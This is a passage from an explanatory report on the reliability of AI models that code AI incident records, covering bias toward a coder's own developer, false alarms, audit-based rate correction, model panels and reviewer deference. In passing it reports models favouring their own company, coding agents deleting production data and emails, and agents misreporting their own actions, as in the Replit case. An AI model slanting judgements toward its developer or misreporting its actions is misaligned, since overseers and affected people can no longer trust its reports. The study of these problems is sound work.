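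But self-preference doesn't predict that. If GPT-4o-mini rated GPT-3.5's harmful replies leniently and the Gemini judge didn't, the two would agree *less* about GPT-3.5. If each judge were lenient toward the model from its own family, agreement would fall for both counsellors, perhaps by the same amount. It would be far more informative to know which judge was milder when they disagreed. They disagreed on about 230 of GPT-3.5's replies, and agreement would be 60.3% whether GPT-4o-mini was the milder judge in 115 of these or in 200. A figure of 200 would suggest leniency if GPT-4o-mini wasn't also the milder judge of Gemini's replies. *MHSafeEval* doesn't report this split, so it provides almost no evidence for or against leniency.

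### The developer's name

News stories usually quote little of a chatbot's text but nearly always name the company. Stating who wrote something had little effect in the experiments on code and medical answers, but two other studies suggest that a company's name can have an effect.

In one experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a file of responses to grade. A single model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to several models. Claude Code gave higher scores to responses attributed to Claude Opus 3 than to those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two datasets. Every agent also gave higher scores to text attributed to a more capable model, which looks like a response to reputation rather than a preference for its own company's models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude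 Code but not in Codex.

The agents mostly gave no sign in their reports that the names had influenced them. So although a reader can use the written reasons that MIT's tracker stores with each label to spot a misread fact, those reasons probably won't show that the company's name tipped a close decision.

The direction of the bias varied in other tasks. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues caution against ranking the models on these results because they developed most of the tasks by testing Claude first.

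*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) is the study closest to incident coding. It asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and measured how favourable each response was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other companies', by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear bias. The estimated bias for xAI was 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model always defends its own company and always condemns the others.

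The most favourable answers show how a coder might be lenient. In response to a blog post about an OpenAI model that had invented grades for applicants to medical training programmes, GPT-5.5 advised the user to take no action against OpenAI, saying the evidence in the post didn't support its title. When DeepSeek's model discussed a report that DeepSeek had improperly harvested OpenAI's data, it dismissed the allegation as an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor. Either objection might be fair, so leniency could be mistaken for ordinary caution, as it could with doubtful posts about Claude.

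These results don't carry over directly to incident records. Finke and Casper asked for open-ended discussion, and in some prompts they asked what the user should do about the company. A model has much less room to slant its answer when a codebook assigns a 2 to severe injuries and a 3 to a death, though it has more on questions such as whether an AI system "directly" caused a harm.

### Swapping the culprit

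Models might also rate a harm differently if an AI system caused it rather than a person. It isn't obvious which way this bias would go. In the kidney experiment, models were more reluctant than people to find patients at fault, but none of the possible culprits was an AI system.

Human judgements give only a rough idea of how models will assign blame. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking scenarios, participants blamed a person who followed an AI system's order more than the system (86.5 versus 57 out of 100), although they thought the outcome depended on both about equally. But when one party asked only for money, participants put more blame on whichever party decided to hack, human or AI. A model that had learned from human judgements could therefore blame AI systems less than people in some stories but not in others.

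No published experiment appears to have taken a real incident report, changed only who or what caused the harm, and measured how a model's codes changed. The design works in other fields. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They changed only the gender of one person involved and had four models assign blame. Most verdicts stayed the same, but the ones that changed consistently favoured women. Making the person under judgement a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. With reductions of that size, a 50% chance of blame would fall to between 48% and 32%.

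The gender of the *other* person mattered even more. Making that person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. An experiment on incident reports should therefore vary the victim as well, because AI companies are sometimes the ones harmed, as OpenAI was in the DeepSeek story.

A culprit-swap test for incident coding could work like this:

1. Choose real reports in which several different culprits would be believable.
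2. Write four versions of each report that differ only in the culprit: the coder's own developer, a rival developer, an unnamed company and a person.
3. Have models from at least two developers code every version in a new conversation, several times, because models sometimes change their labels between runs.
4. For each model, measure the difference in severity between versions, then compare the differences across models.

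The last step helps distinguish a model's preference for its own developer from the effect of the companies' reputations. If Claude and GPT both rate the Anthropic versions 0.2 points milder than the OpenAI versions, both are probably reacting to something they associate with the two companies. If Claude does so but GPT shows no difference, or rates the OpenAI versions milder, leniency towards the coder's own developer is the more likely explanation.

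Severity is the best score to start with, because it shouldn't depend on who or what caused the harm. In the bromide case, the man would have spent three weeks in hospital whether the suggestion came from ChatGPT, Claude or a friend. Responsibility can depend on the source, since a pharmacist who recommended bromide would have had a professional duty to know better, and a coder could reasonably blame the pharmacist more than a chatbot. A change in the responsibility code would therefore be evidence of bias only if the test replaced one company with another in the same role.

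Using each report more than once also makes the test far more sensitive than comparing two developers' separate incidents. If a coder missed 30% of severe incidents under one company's name and 10% under another's, about ten of 50 severe reports would change from severe to not severe when the name changed. If the name had no effect, the chance of all ten changes going in the same direction would be about one in 500. Random changes between runs would make the effect harder to detect, so a real test would need more reports or more repeats. A test with 50 reports, four versions of each, two models and three runs would take 1,200 codings, fewer than MIT's tracker needed to cover its 1,600 incidents once.

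Researchers would have to change the product names, executives and company statements in each edited report to match the newly blamed company. Lesser-known incidents would be safer to use, because a model may recognise a famous case such as Adam Raine's and know that the chatbot was ChatGPT. Quoted chatbot text is harder to handle, because a coder might respond to the style of the quotation rather than the name beside it. Researchers could separate the two effects by pairing each company's name with each chatbot's text, so that some reports attribute Claude's words to ChatGPT and others do the reverse.

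## How coding errors change counts and trends

Even a coder that favours no developer can distort a published count, and the risk is greatest when the harm is rare. One example is the Loss of Control Observatory's count of reports on X of AI systems misbehaving, which newspapers in several countries have presented as evidence that such misbehaviour is rising rapidly.

### False alarms among rare events

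Of the 183,420 posts that passed the observatory's first screening, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 895 (0.49%) as credible. If it correctly rejected 99.75% of the posts that didn't describe a real incident, the other 0.25% would be about 460 false positives, or about half of the posts it flagged.

The test on 52 posts was too small to reliably detect a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Even if none of the 52 had described an incident, a coder with that rate would have had an 88% chance of raising no false alarms. That result would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 5.6%. Claude flagged only 0.49% of all the posts, so its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that, which is a tighter limit than the test could provide. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.25%, the researchers would have needed to test about 1,200 posts without an incident and find no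 false alarms.

It would be much easier to have experts read some of the flagged posts. If they read a random 200 of the 895 and confirmed half, the share they would confirm among all 895 would probably be between 44% and 56%. Missed incidents are harder to estimate. If experts read 1,000 random posts that Claude had not flagged and found one incident, that would suggest about 180 missed incidents in total, but the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 1,000. Reading more of the posts that scored 3 or 4 would narrow this range, since most of the missed incidents are probably among them.

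### A fivefold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of screened posts rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449.

A constant rate of false alarms can't explain this growth. If all 65 early incidents were false alarms, the rate would be 0.21%. At that rate, the 53,449 later posts would have produced 112 false alarms, leaving 207 incidents unexplained. A constant rate of false alarms would actually make the growth look smaller. If 0.1% of screened posts were false alarms in both periods, removing them would leave 34 incidents in the first period and 266 in the last, almost an eightfold increase. Missing a constant share of incidents would not change the ratio.

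False alarms alone could have produced the rise only if their rate had gone from 0.21% to 0.60%. The same model scored all the posts with the same prompt, so the posts would have had to change. If Claude wrongly flagged 1% of posts about coding agents and 0.1% of other posts, for example, posts about coding agents would have had to grow from 12% of the total to 55%. A shift that large seems unlikely in five months, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. Several products that act on a user's behalf came out during the study, including OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that deleted its user's emails. The scoring model also listed the AI systems that each post mentioned, so the researchers could check how the mix changed.

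The researchers could also check whether the stronger cases grew as fast as the weaker ones. According to their prompt for Claude, scores of 7 to 9 should be a reliable indicator of trends when added up over time. Only 30 incidents scored that high, which is too few to show much, but the 182 that scored 6 or more might be enough.

The study's significance tests show that the difference in daily counts is far too large to be due to chance. A regression puts growth at about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after adjusting for the volume of posts about scheming and of negative posts about AI. But all these calculations treat every label as correct, so a change in Claude's error rate would look the same as a real change in what the study counts.

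Even if every label were right, the rise could have several causes. If people gave agents five times as many tasks and the agents misbehaved equally often per task, incidents would increase fivefold and more people would be harmed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figures on total use and say they can't separate greater use from worse behavior. Users may also have become more willing to report problems. Publicity around the deleted emails, for example, could well have prompted other people to share screenshots they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The number of well-documented public complaints probably rose sharply, but the data can't show whether agents became more likely to disobey.

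### The figures for summer 2026

The later figures don't continue the trend:

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

The daily rate of incidents in July was about the same as in February and March. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month, July would have had around 1,900. The headlines about cases nearly doubling are accurate for June to July, but June was a low month by the observatory's earlier count.

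The News International nevertheless wrote of AI systems deceiving users at a "record pace". InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian report, wrote that each of the last two months had set a record. If it meant June and July, the claim conflicts with the published study. The study's 319 incidents up to 12 March fell in two calendar months, so at least one of those months must have had 160 or more, which is above June's 158. Either the observatory has since changed how it counts, or the press garbled the claim. Reports also disagree about what the observatory's total of 1,664 incidents covers. The headline in IT之家 assigns them all to 2026, while Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes them as all incidents tracked by August.

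The press reports don't give the number of posts screened in June and July, so a reader can't repeat the calculation about constant false alarms. InternetUA reports the observatory's warning that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public. It adds that the share of cases with more serious consequences also rose. That share is less sensitive than a count to the volume of posts, but it relies on Claude's ratings of harm, which the test on 52 posts didn't cover.

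Other records show different trends. According to Atherton, the human-edited AI Incident Database added about 30 incidents a month in June and July 2025. It added 49 a month in the summer of 2026. These figures are based on when editors added the incidents, not when the harms occurred. According to the OECD website, incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Composite narratives also inflate the OECD monitor's count. For example, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records general press coverage of disobedient chatbots as an incident.

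### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

To find out whether severe incidents became more common, researchers compare how often a label occurs in texts from different years. Social scientists often make the same kind of comparison between parties, newspapers or genders. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labelling errors lead to the wrong answer in such comparisons.

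They took 37 labelling tasks from published research, all with existing human labels, and had 18 models repeat the work using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with the human labels and then with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researchers treated the result from the human labels as correct and counted three kinds of error. These are the results for the best model and one of the smallest:

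| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, when the human labels showed no significant difference | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed effect, when the human labels showed one | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Effect in the wrong direction, when the human labels showed one | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real effect, its estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

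Coding errors can hide a real change or create a false one. Suppose 10% of incidents were severe last year and 20% are severe this year, and a model catches 80% of severe cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured share will rise from 12.5% to 20%, so the real difference of 10 points shrinks to 7.5 and becomes easier to miss. Now suppose the true share is 10% in both years, but this year's reports are more dramatic and the model wrongly flags 10% of the milder cases. The measured share will rise from 12.5% to 17%, although the true share has not changed. A comparison of two developers can show a false difference in the same way if the errors favour one of them.

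The 31% figure shouldn't be applied to current models, because the study tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones will probably make fewer labelling errors. The measure is also strict. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.04 and the model's gave 0.06, the study counted a missed effect, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common close to the 0.05 threshold, where the risk of a false alarm approached 70%, but they remained substantial further from it, so borderline cases don't explain all of them.

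Prompt style had little effect on whether a conclusion was wrong. Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, or included examples, accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that the researchers' analysis could explain, and the analysis explained only 15% of the total variation. Yet someone free to choose among all the models and prompts could have produced a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reversed 68% of the real effects. Both findings can be true because no style of prompt is reliably safer, but rewording any prompt changes some labels, and a few changed labels can be enough to alter a conclusion. An organisation that tried several prompts and published the most striking trend could therefore mislead its readers even if it changed no labels by hand.

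Agreement among human coders didn't predict the risk of wrong conclusions either. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so most of the tasks with a known agreement score had perfect agreement. More usefully, they found that a model can pass the alternative annotator test, which checks whether it could replace a human coder, and still lead to wrong conclusions. The test measures how well a model's labels match people's from case to case, but a comparison between years or companies depends on whether the mismatches are spread evenly between them.

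### Correcting a rate

Researchers can correct a model's rate if experts independently code a random sample of the cases. Suppose a record contains 10,000 cases and the model codes 12% of them as severe. Experts then audit 400 cases drawn at random, in which the model's share is also 12%:

| | Experts: severe | Experts: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: severe** | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| **Model: not severe** | 8 | 344 | 352 |
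| **Total** | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The experts downgraded 20 cases and upgraded 8. The model's sensitivity, the share of severe cases it caught, is 28/36, or 77.8%. Its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly left alone, is 344/364, or 94.5%. The rate the model reports combines the severe cases it catches with its false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

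Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.945 − 1) / (0.778 + 0.945 − 1) = 9%

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the formula also works for later batches of cases. For example, it would correct a reported rate of 15% the next year to 13.2%.

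The formula becomes unstable when the harm is rare. With the observatory's uncorrected rate of 0.49% and an assumed sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate is still 0.49% if specificity is 99.9%, but it falls to 0.30% at 99.75% and to slightly below zero, which is impossible, at 99.5%. A correction therefore requires knowing specificity to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and an audit of a few hundred random posts can't measure it that precisely.

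Prediction-powered inference is a more direct method. It takes the model's rate for all cases and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the audit sample:

corrected rate = 12% + (8 − 20) / 400 = 12% − 3% = 9%

The uncertainty comes mostly from the audit. Each audited case has a difference of +1 if the experts upgraded it, −1 if they downgraded it and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is 0.0691, and the variance of the model's own labels is 0.1056:

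standard error = √(0.0691 / 400 + 0.1056 / 10,000) = 1.35 percentage points

The 95% interval is therefore about 6.3% to 11.7%. Without the correction, the 10,000 model labels would give an interval of 11.4% to 12.6%, which is much narrower but doesn't contain the corrected rate.

However, the experts' labels alone also give an estimate of 9% (36 severe cases out of 400), with an interval of about 6.2% to 11.8%. Adding the model's 10,000 labels narrows this interval about as much as 47 more expert labels would. The gain is small because the model disagreed with the experts on 28 cases, almost as many as the 36 they coded as severe.

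A more accurate model would narrow the interval much more. If the experts had downgraded four cases and upgraded two, and the model's overall rate had been 9.5%, the interval would have been about 7.7% to 10.3%. Getting that precision from people alone would take nearly 1,800 labels. Giving the model's labels less weight can also narrow the interval. In the original example, counting them at roughly half weight in both the full record and the audit would narrow it to about 6.8% to 11.2%. Confidence-driven inference, one of the methods Baumann and colleagues tested, learns a weight like this from the data.

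All of this depends on how researchers draw the audit sample. If the experts checked only cases that the model had coded as severe, they would confirm 28 of 48 and lower the rate from 12% to 7%, but the new rate would leave out the severe cases the model had missed. Researchers can include more of the rare or doubtful cases, but they have to know each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

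The corrected figure also estimates what the experts would have found if they had coded everything, which may differ from the truth. If the experts agree as little as the two in MIT's severity pilot did, the figure could depend heavily on who does the audit.

### False alarms and missed effects

Correcting a rate makes false alarms less likely, but it can also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose a record has 10,000 cases a year and experts audit 400 from each year, with results as precise as in the example. The corrected rate would have to change by about 3.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. A real rise from 9% to 12%, a one-third increase in severe harm, would often go undetected. With uncorrected labels, a change of 0.9 points would be enough, but it might come entirely from a change in the model's errors.

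Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels and found a trade-off between false alarms and missed effects. Simply mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false alarms in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no real difference. Using 100 human labels and no model labels produced them in about 10%. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to about the intended 5%, and a related method, design-based supervised learning, also lowered it considerably. But the corrected estimates missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did.

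On average, 1,000 human labels alone had the lowest overall risk, at about 20%, lower than any method that included a model. This is a little surprising, because a model's labels should add some information if researchers weight them well. One possible reason is that researchers have to estimate the weights from a small sample. Adding a strong model's labels did reduce the overall risk when the researchers had very few human labels.

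Whether false alarms or missed cases are worse depends on how people use the record. A regulator looking for early signs of a new kind of harm may accept several false alarms to avoid missing a real case, since it can investigate before acting. A newspaper that reports a surge in severe incidents has less excuse for false alarms, because many of its readers will never see a correction.

### Breaks in a series

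Changing the model partway through a series can create a false trend even if the new model is better. Suppose 9% of cases are severe every year. The model in the worked example would code 12% as severe. A newer model that catches 90% of severe cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would code 9% as severe. A chart that joins the two sets of results would show severe harm falling by a quarter in the year of the switch, even though the true share had not changed.

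This is a practical problem for MIT's tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers to policymakers as a way to follow trends. The team compared eight models partly to improve its coding, so it has a good reason to switch models. The tracker's developer has already handled one change in method properly. *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) announced a new severity scale, from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, and changes to how the tool processed reports. The developer then used the new version to recode every incident, so that old and new cases would be comparable. Converting the old scores would have taken less work but been less accurate, since an old 6 might belong at 3 or 4 on the new scale.

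Changing the codebook can make earlier and later counts incomparable, even if the model stays the same. For example, MIT's tracker later added psychological harm to its severity scale. If 5% of incidents involved severe psychological harm and no other severe harm, this addition would raise the severe share from 9% to 14%. Every new label could be correct, but a chart would be misleading if only incidents added after the change were coded for psychological harm.

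Recoding everything is easy for a database of 1,600 incidents but harder for the OECD's monitor, whose models reject most of the roughly 1,000 news events they receive each day. Recoding only the published entries would remove incidents that the new model rejects but wouldn't recover any that an older model wrongly discarded. To recover those, the OECD would have to process hundreds of thousands of old events for each year of the series. The observatory may not be able to collect the same set of posts again, because users can delete them.

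If researchers can't recode every case, they can have the old and new models code the same random sample from each period and measure the gap between their results, while the old model is still available. Alternatively, experts can audit a random sample from every period, and researchers can use the audit to correct that period's rate. Changing the model then doesn't create a false trend, because every estimate is corrected against the experts' labels. The experts still have to apply the same rules throughout, and some should recode older cases to check whether their standards have shifted.

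Recoding can also introduce bias. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include later developments in a 2024 case, such as a death or a court ruling, that the original report didn't mention, but it can't include later developments in an incident from last week. If the model uses this extra information, it may rate older incidents as more severe than recent ones, and the recoded series would then show harm becoming milder over time.

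## Safeguards for a record that models help to build

Using an expert audit to correct a rate fixes the total but leaves most of the wrong entries unchanged, which can affect a journalist looking for a single case or a company looking up its own name. Other safeguards aim to catch wrong labels before publication. Most need little computing but a lot of expert time. The easiest, asking several models instead of one, gives less protection than it seems to.

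### Asking several models

The largest test of a panel on incident records comes from software security. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, examined whether real events supported an expert ranking of security risks published by OWASP, a software security organisation. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. Each incident then went into one of three tiers, which served as a rough measure of confidence. The tier was "agree" if all three models chose the same category, "split" if only two did, and "disagree" if all three differed.

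In hand checks, the accuracy of the labels varied widely by category. Labels of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, were right 93% of the time. Labels of attacks on the databases that models search by meaning were right 13% of the time, because the models confused these attacks with data poisoning. Voting can do little about categories that overlap. The 323 hand checks of precision covered only technical security reports, not the 342 reports written like news stories, which most resemble the contents of the AI Incident Database.

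For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of harm involving AI agents in a project called ROGUE-AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled each report independently, with kappas from 0.65 for whether a decision by the agent caused the harm to 0.88 for who, if anyone, was the attacker. The two models disagreed on at least one value in 134 incidents, and the project used GPT-5.6-luna as a tie-breaker. That left 22 values on which all three models differed. Another model pass applied the codebook's tie-break rules to these, and an author then made the final decision on each.

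An author also read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and root cause in all of them, but a sample of 30 can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. In a second check, GPT-5.6-luna labelled 72 of the incidents again without seeing the earlier labels and gave the same root cause in only 55. It had already helped to settle some of those labels, so this check wasn't fully independent either.

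### Why models agree on wrong answers

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with this formula:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the models' errors)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the panel was worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.56 = 1.8. On a dataset about safety, the panel was again worth 1.4 judges, and its majority vote was right 68% of the time, no better than its members' average of 71%.

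*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with older models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the study compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all given the same wrong answer. The whole panel did no better than its best member. The Loss of Control Observatory's test of paired models had a similar result.

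Shared training is a likely reason that models make the same errors. Developers train their models on much of the same text and tune them in similar ways. If many news stories repeat a lawsuit's allegations as fact, for example, several models could learn to do the same, and a vote among them wouldn't reveal the error. However, the cause isn't settled. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company did, and question difficulty explained little of this overlap. When they trained small models with one common tuning method, the correlation between errors fell slightly.

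Models can also agree with each other on a standard that people don't share. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models rate chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, each of which three people had also rated. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
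| Whether the answer did what the task required | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On acceptable language, the models agreed with each other exactly as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high. On the task requirements, which a rater can check, it was 88% as high. The study had only one checkable question, so the contrast may not hold for other questions. If it holds for incidents, a panel should be more useful for counting injuries than for deciding who was responsible.

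Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of these models would match a human rater on the two more subjective questions. Their figures are slightly more encouraging. Converting the angles they report into correlations with human ratings of acceptable language gives about 0.25 for one model and about 0.40 for an unlimited panel of models, compared with 0.43 for another person. Averaging removes much of the random error but leaves the errors that the models share.

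A more varied panel can do better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. Combining six leading models with five small ones gave 3.8 effective judges and the best majority vote on the safety dataset (71.3%). On the other dataset, the three leading models did better without the small ones. Small models are therefore more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for outvoting better models.

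Disagreement between models is a good indicator that a case is hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that when models disagreed about texts from political science studies, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60%. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that models from different providers disagree far more often than models from the same provider, and that telling one model to imitate different experts produces little variation.

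Kohli's results indicate how much a team would gain by reading only the cases that divide a panel. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. The panel made about 280 mistakes altogether, so someone who read the other 681 items (68%) would have seen 90% of the mistakes. Kohli deliberately included many contested items, so an ordinary record should need less reading. Only a random audit could find the unanimous mistakes.

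### Reviewers who see the model's label first

People tend to accept the labels they are shown, so having a person approve each one is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled quotes from community discussions by theme. When annotators worked without suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by a majority of them. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81% to 87%. One rare theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19.

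Showing reviewers the model's suggestions also makes validation unreliable. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, even though the model was the same. A team that measures the model's accuracy by how often reviewers overrule it will overstate that accuracy in the same way.

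The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the difference may be because annotators were also asked whether the suggestions were helpful. So a team may lose little time by hiding the model's label.

Paying reviewers more for accuracy may not help. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. People corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure themselves, so a review form should make it as easy to reject a label as to accept it.

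Experts may defer less than crowd workers, but they still defer sometimes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a clinical threshold to the same side as the AI system's, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. That is 7% of all assessments, but the rate must have been higher when the advice was wrong, because the 560 include cases in which it was correct.

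The usual remedy is to have reviewers record their own label before seeing the model's, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring things about speakers from what they say. The model's label is still useful afterwards, because it sometimes reflects a detail the annotator overlooked.

Lambros and Wilson had a reviewer label 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' votes, and published both the blind and the final labels. The blind label differed from the models' consensus in about 75% of incidents, or roughly 900. The final label differed in only 553, so the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least about 350 cases after seeing the votes. Without the blind labels, nobody would know about these changes. Some surely corrected the reviewer's own mistakes and others may have been deference, but with a single reviewer there is no way to tell which.

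### Where expert time does the most good

Random audits are the only safeguard here that can find mistakes shared by every model. They also provide the data needed to correct a published rate. Their weakness is that severe harm is rare, so most of the cases an expert reads will be mild ones that the model coded correctly.

Reading every case that a model coded as severe is a more efficient way to remove false alarms, and readers are most likely to cite these cases. However, this check can't find severe cases that the model missed. It can also influence reviewers, because they know the model's label if they see only "severe" cases. Mixing in unlabeled ordinary cases, and removing the labels from the severe ones, would solve this.

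A held-out test set, like the one planned for MIT's tracker, shows whether prompts work on cases other than those used to write them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also plans to recode the whole database with its new model and prompts. But if a team tries ten prompts on a test set and keeps the best, the set has become part of the tuning data, and the team needs new cases to test on.

Experts can also check the report itself. Wang and colleagues compared their 253 incidents with the most detailed source available, such as a company's account of the failure. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model name, and found that two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so even a perfect coder working from the headline would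 have got the case wrong.

For some agent incidents, researchers can test the reported cause. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline, at $3.28 per replication, each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. In the Replit case, current models deleted the production data in about half of the sessions where the tests shared a database with the live site, and in none of the 15 control sessions. This shows that the shared database could cause such a deletion, but doesn't prove that it did at Replit. Researchers also can't use this method for harms such as bromide poisoning, which they can't replicate.

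### Separating the coder from the accused

Hiding the developer's name from the coder directly targets leniency toward that developer. The best evidence that names can distort ratings comes from outside incident coding. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model rated otherwise identical business models about 13 percentage points higher when the prompt named Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer than when it named an unknown person.

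A team could replace company and product names with "Developer A" and "Chatbot A" before coding severity. Some incidents would still be identifiable because they are famous, and the style of a quoted reply may also identify the chatbot. Questions about responsibility need more context, such as whether the company had issued a warning. The team can give the coder those facts after it has recorded a severity score.

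Another option is to choose a coder from a different developer than the accused system, which avoids family preference. But this can create a bias if each company's incidents go to a different coder. Suppose Claude codes OpenAI's incidents and GPT codes Anthropic's. If GPT would mark 12% of any set of incidents as severe and Claude would mark 9%, Anthropic will look a third worse even if the two companies' incidents are identical. It is safer to have every model code every incident, and to publish all the labels. If any one model's label can send a case to an expert, a model that is lenient toward its own developer can't by itself keep the case from review.

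An agent's account of its own conduct especially needs an outside check, because models rate their own actions too favourably within the same conversation. Wang and colleagues let no agent check its own work. In their replications, they used ordinary software to inspect files, databases and sent messages for evidence of harm. They ignored what the agent reported because agents in several of the original incidents, including Replit's, had misreported their actions. A company investigating a real failure could do the same with its logs if it kept them and let someone else read them.

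### Reasons, versions and appeals

Mylius found that the reasons stored in MIT's tracker usually showed how a misclassification had happened. The tracker's first version also had the model rate whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable classification. Storing the exact source passage as well would make checking faster. Software can confirm that the passage appears in the report, which would catch invented details, and a reviewer can then judge whether it supports the label. A real quotation can still be misleading if the next paragraph contradicts it, so some reviewers need to read the whole report.

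Publishing the codebook, prompts and model versions lets outsiders repeat the work, which they can't do with the OECD's monitor. Lambros and Wilson published nearly everything, including each model's votes. But their incident numbers don't link to the original databases, so a reader who doubts a label can't easily look up the case. Keeping the old labels after recoding lets readers see whether an incident changed category because of new facts or a new model. Anyone who submits a report could word it to sway the model that codes it, which is one more reason to compare some labels with an expert's.

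Corrections and appeals can add facts that emerge later, such as a court ruling, and fix errors that only the people involved would notice. Their main risk is that companies will use them more than victims do. A company has a reason to challenge a "severe" label and the staff to do it, while an injured person may not know the entry exists. If most appeals ask for milder labels, recorded harm will fall over time even if every correction is right. The record's maintainers can limit this by publishing each change with its reason and by basing rates on the random audit, which doesn't depend on who complains.

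### What the law requires companies to report

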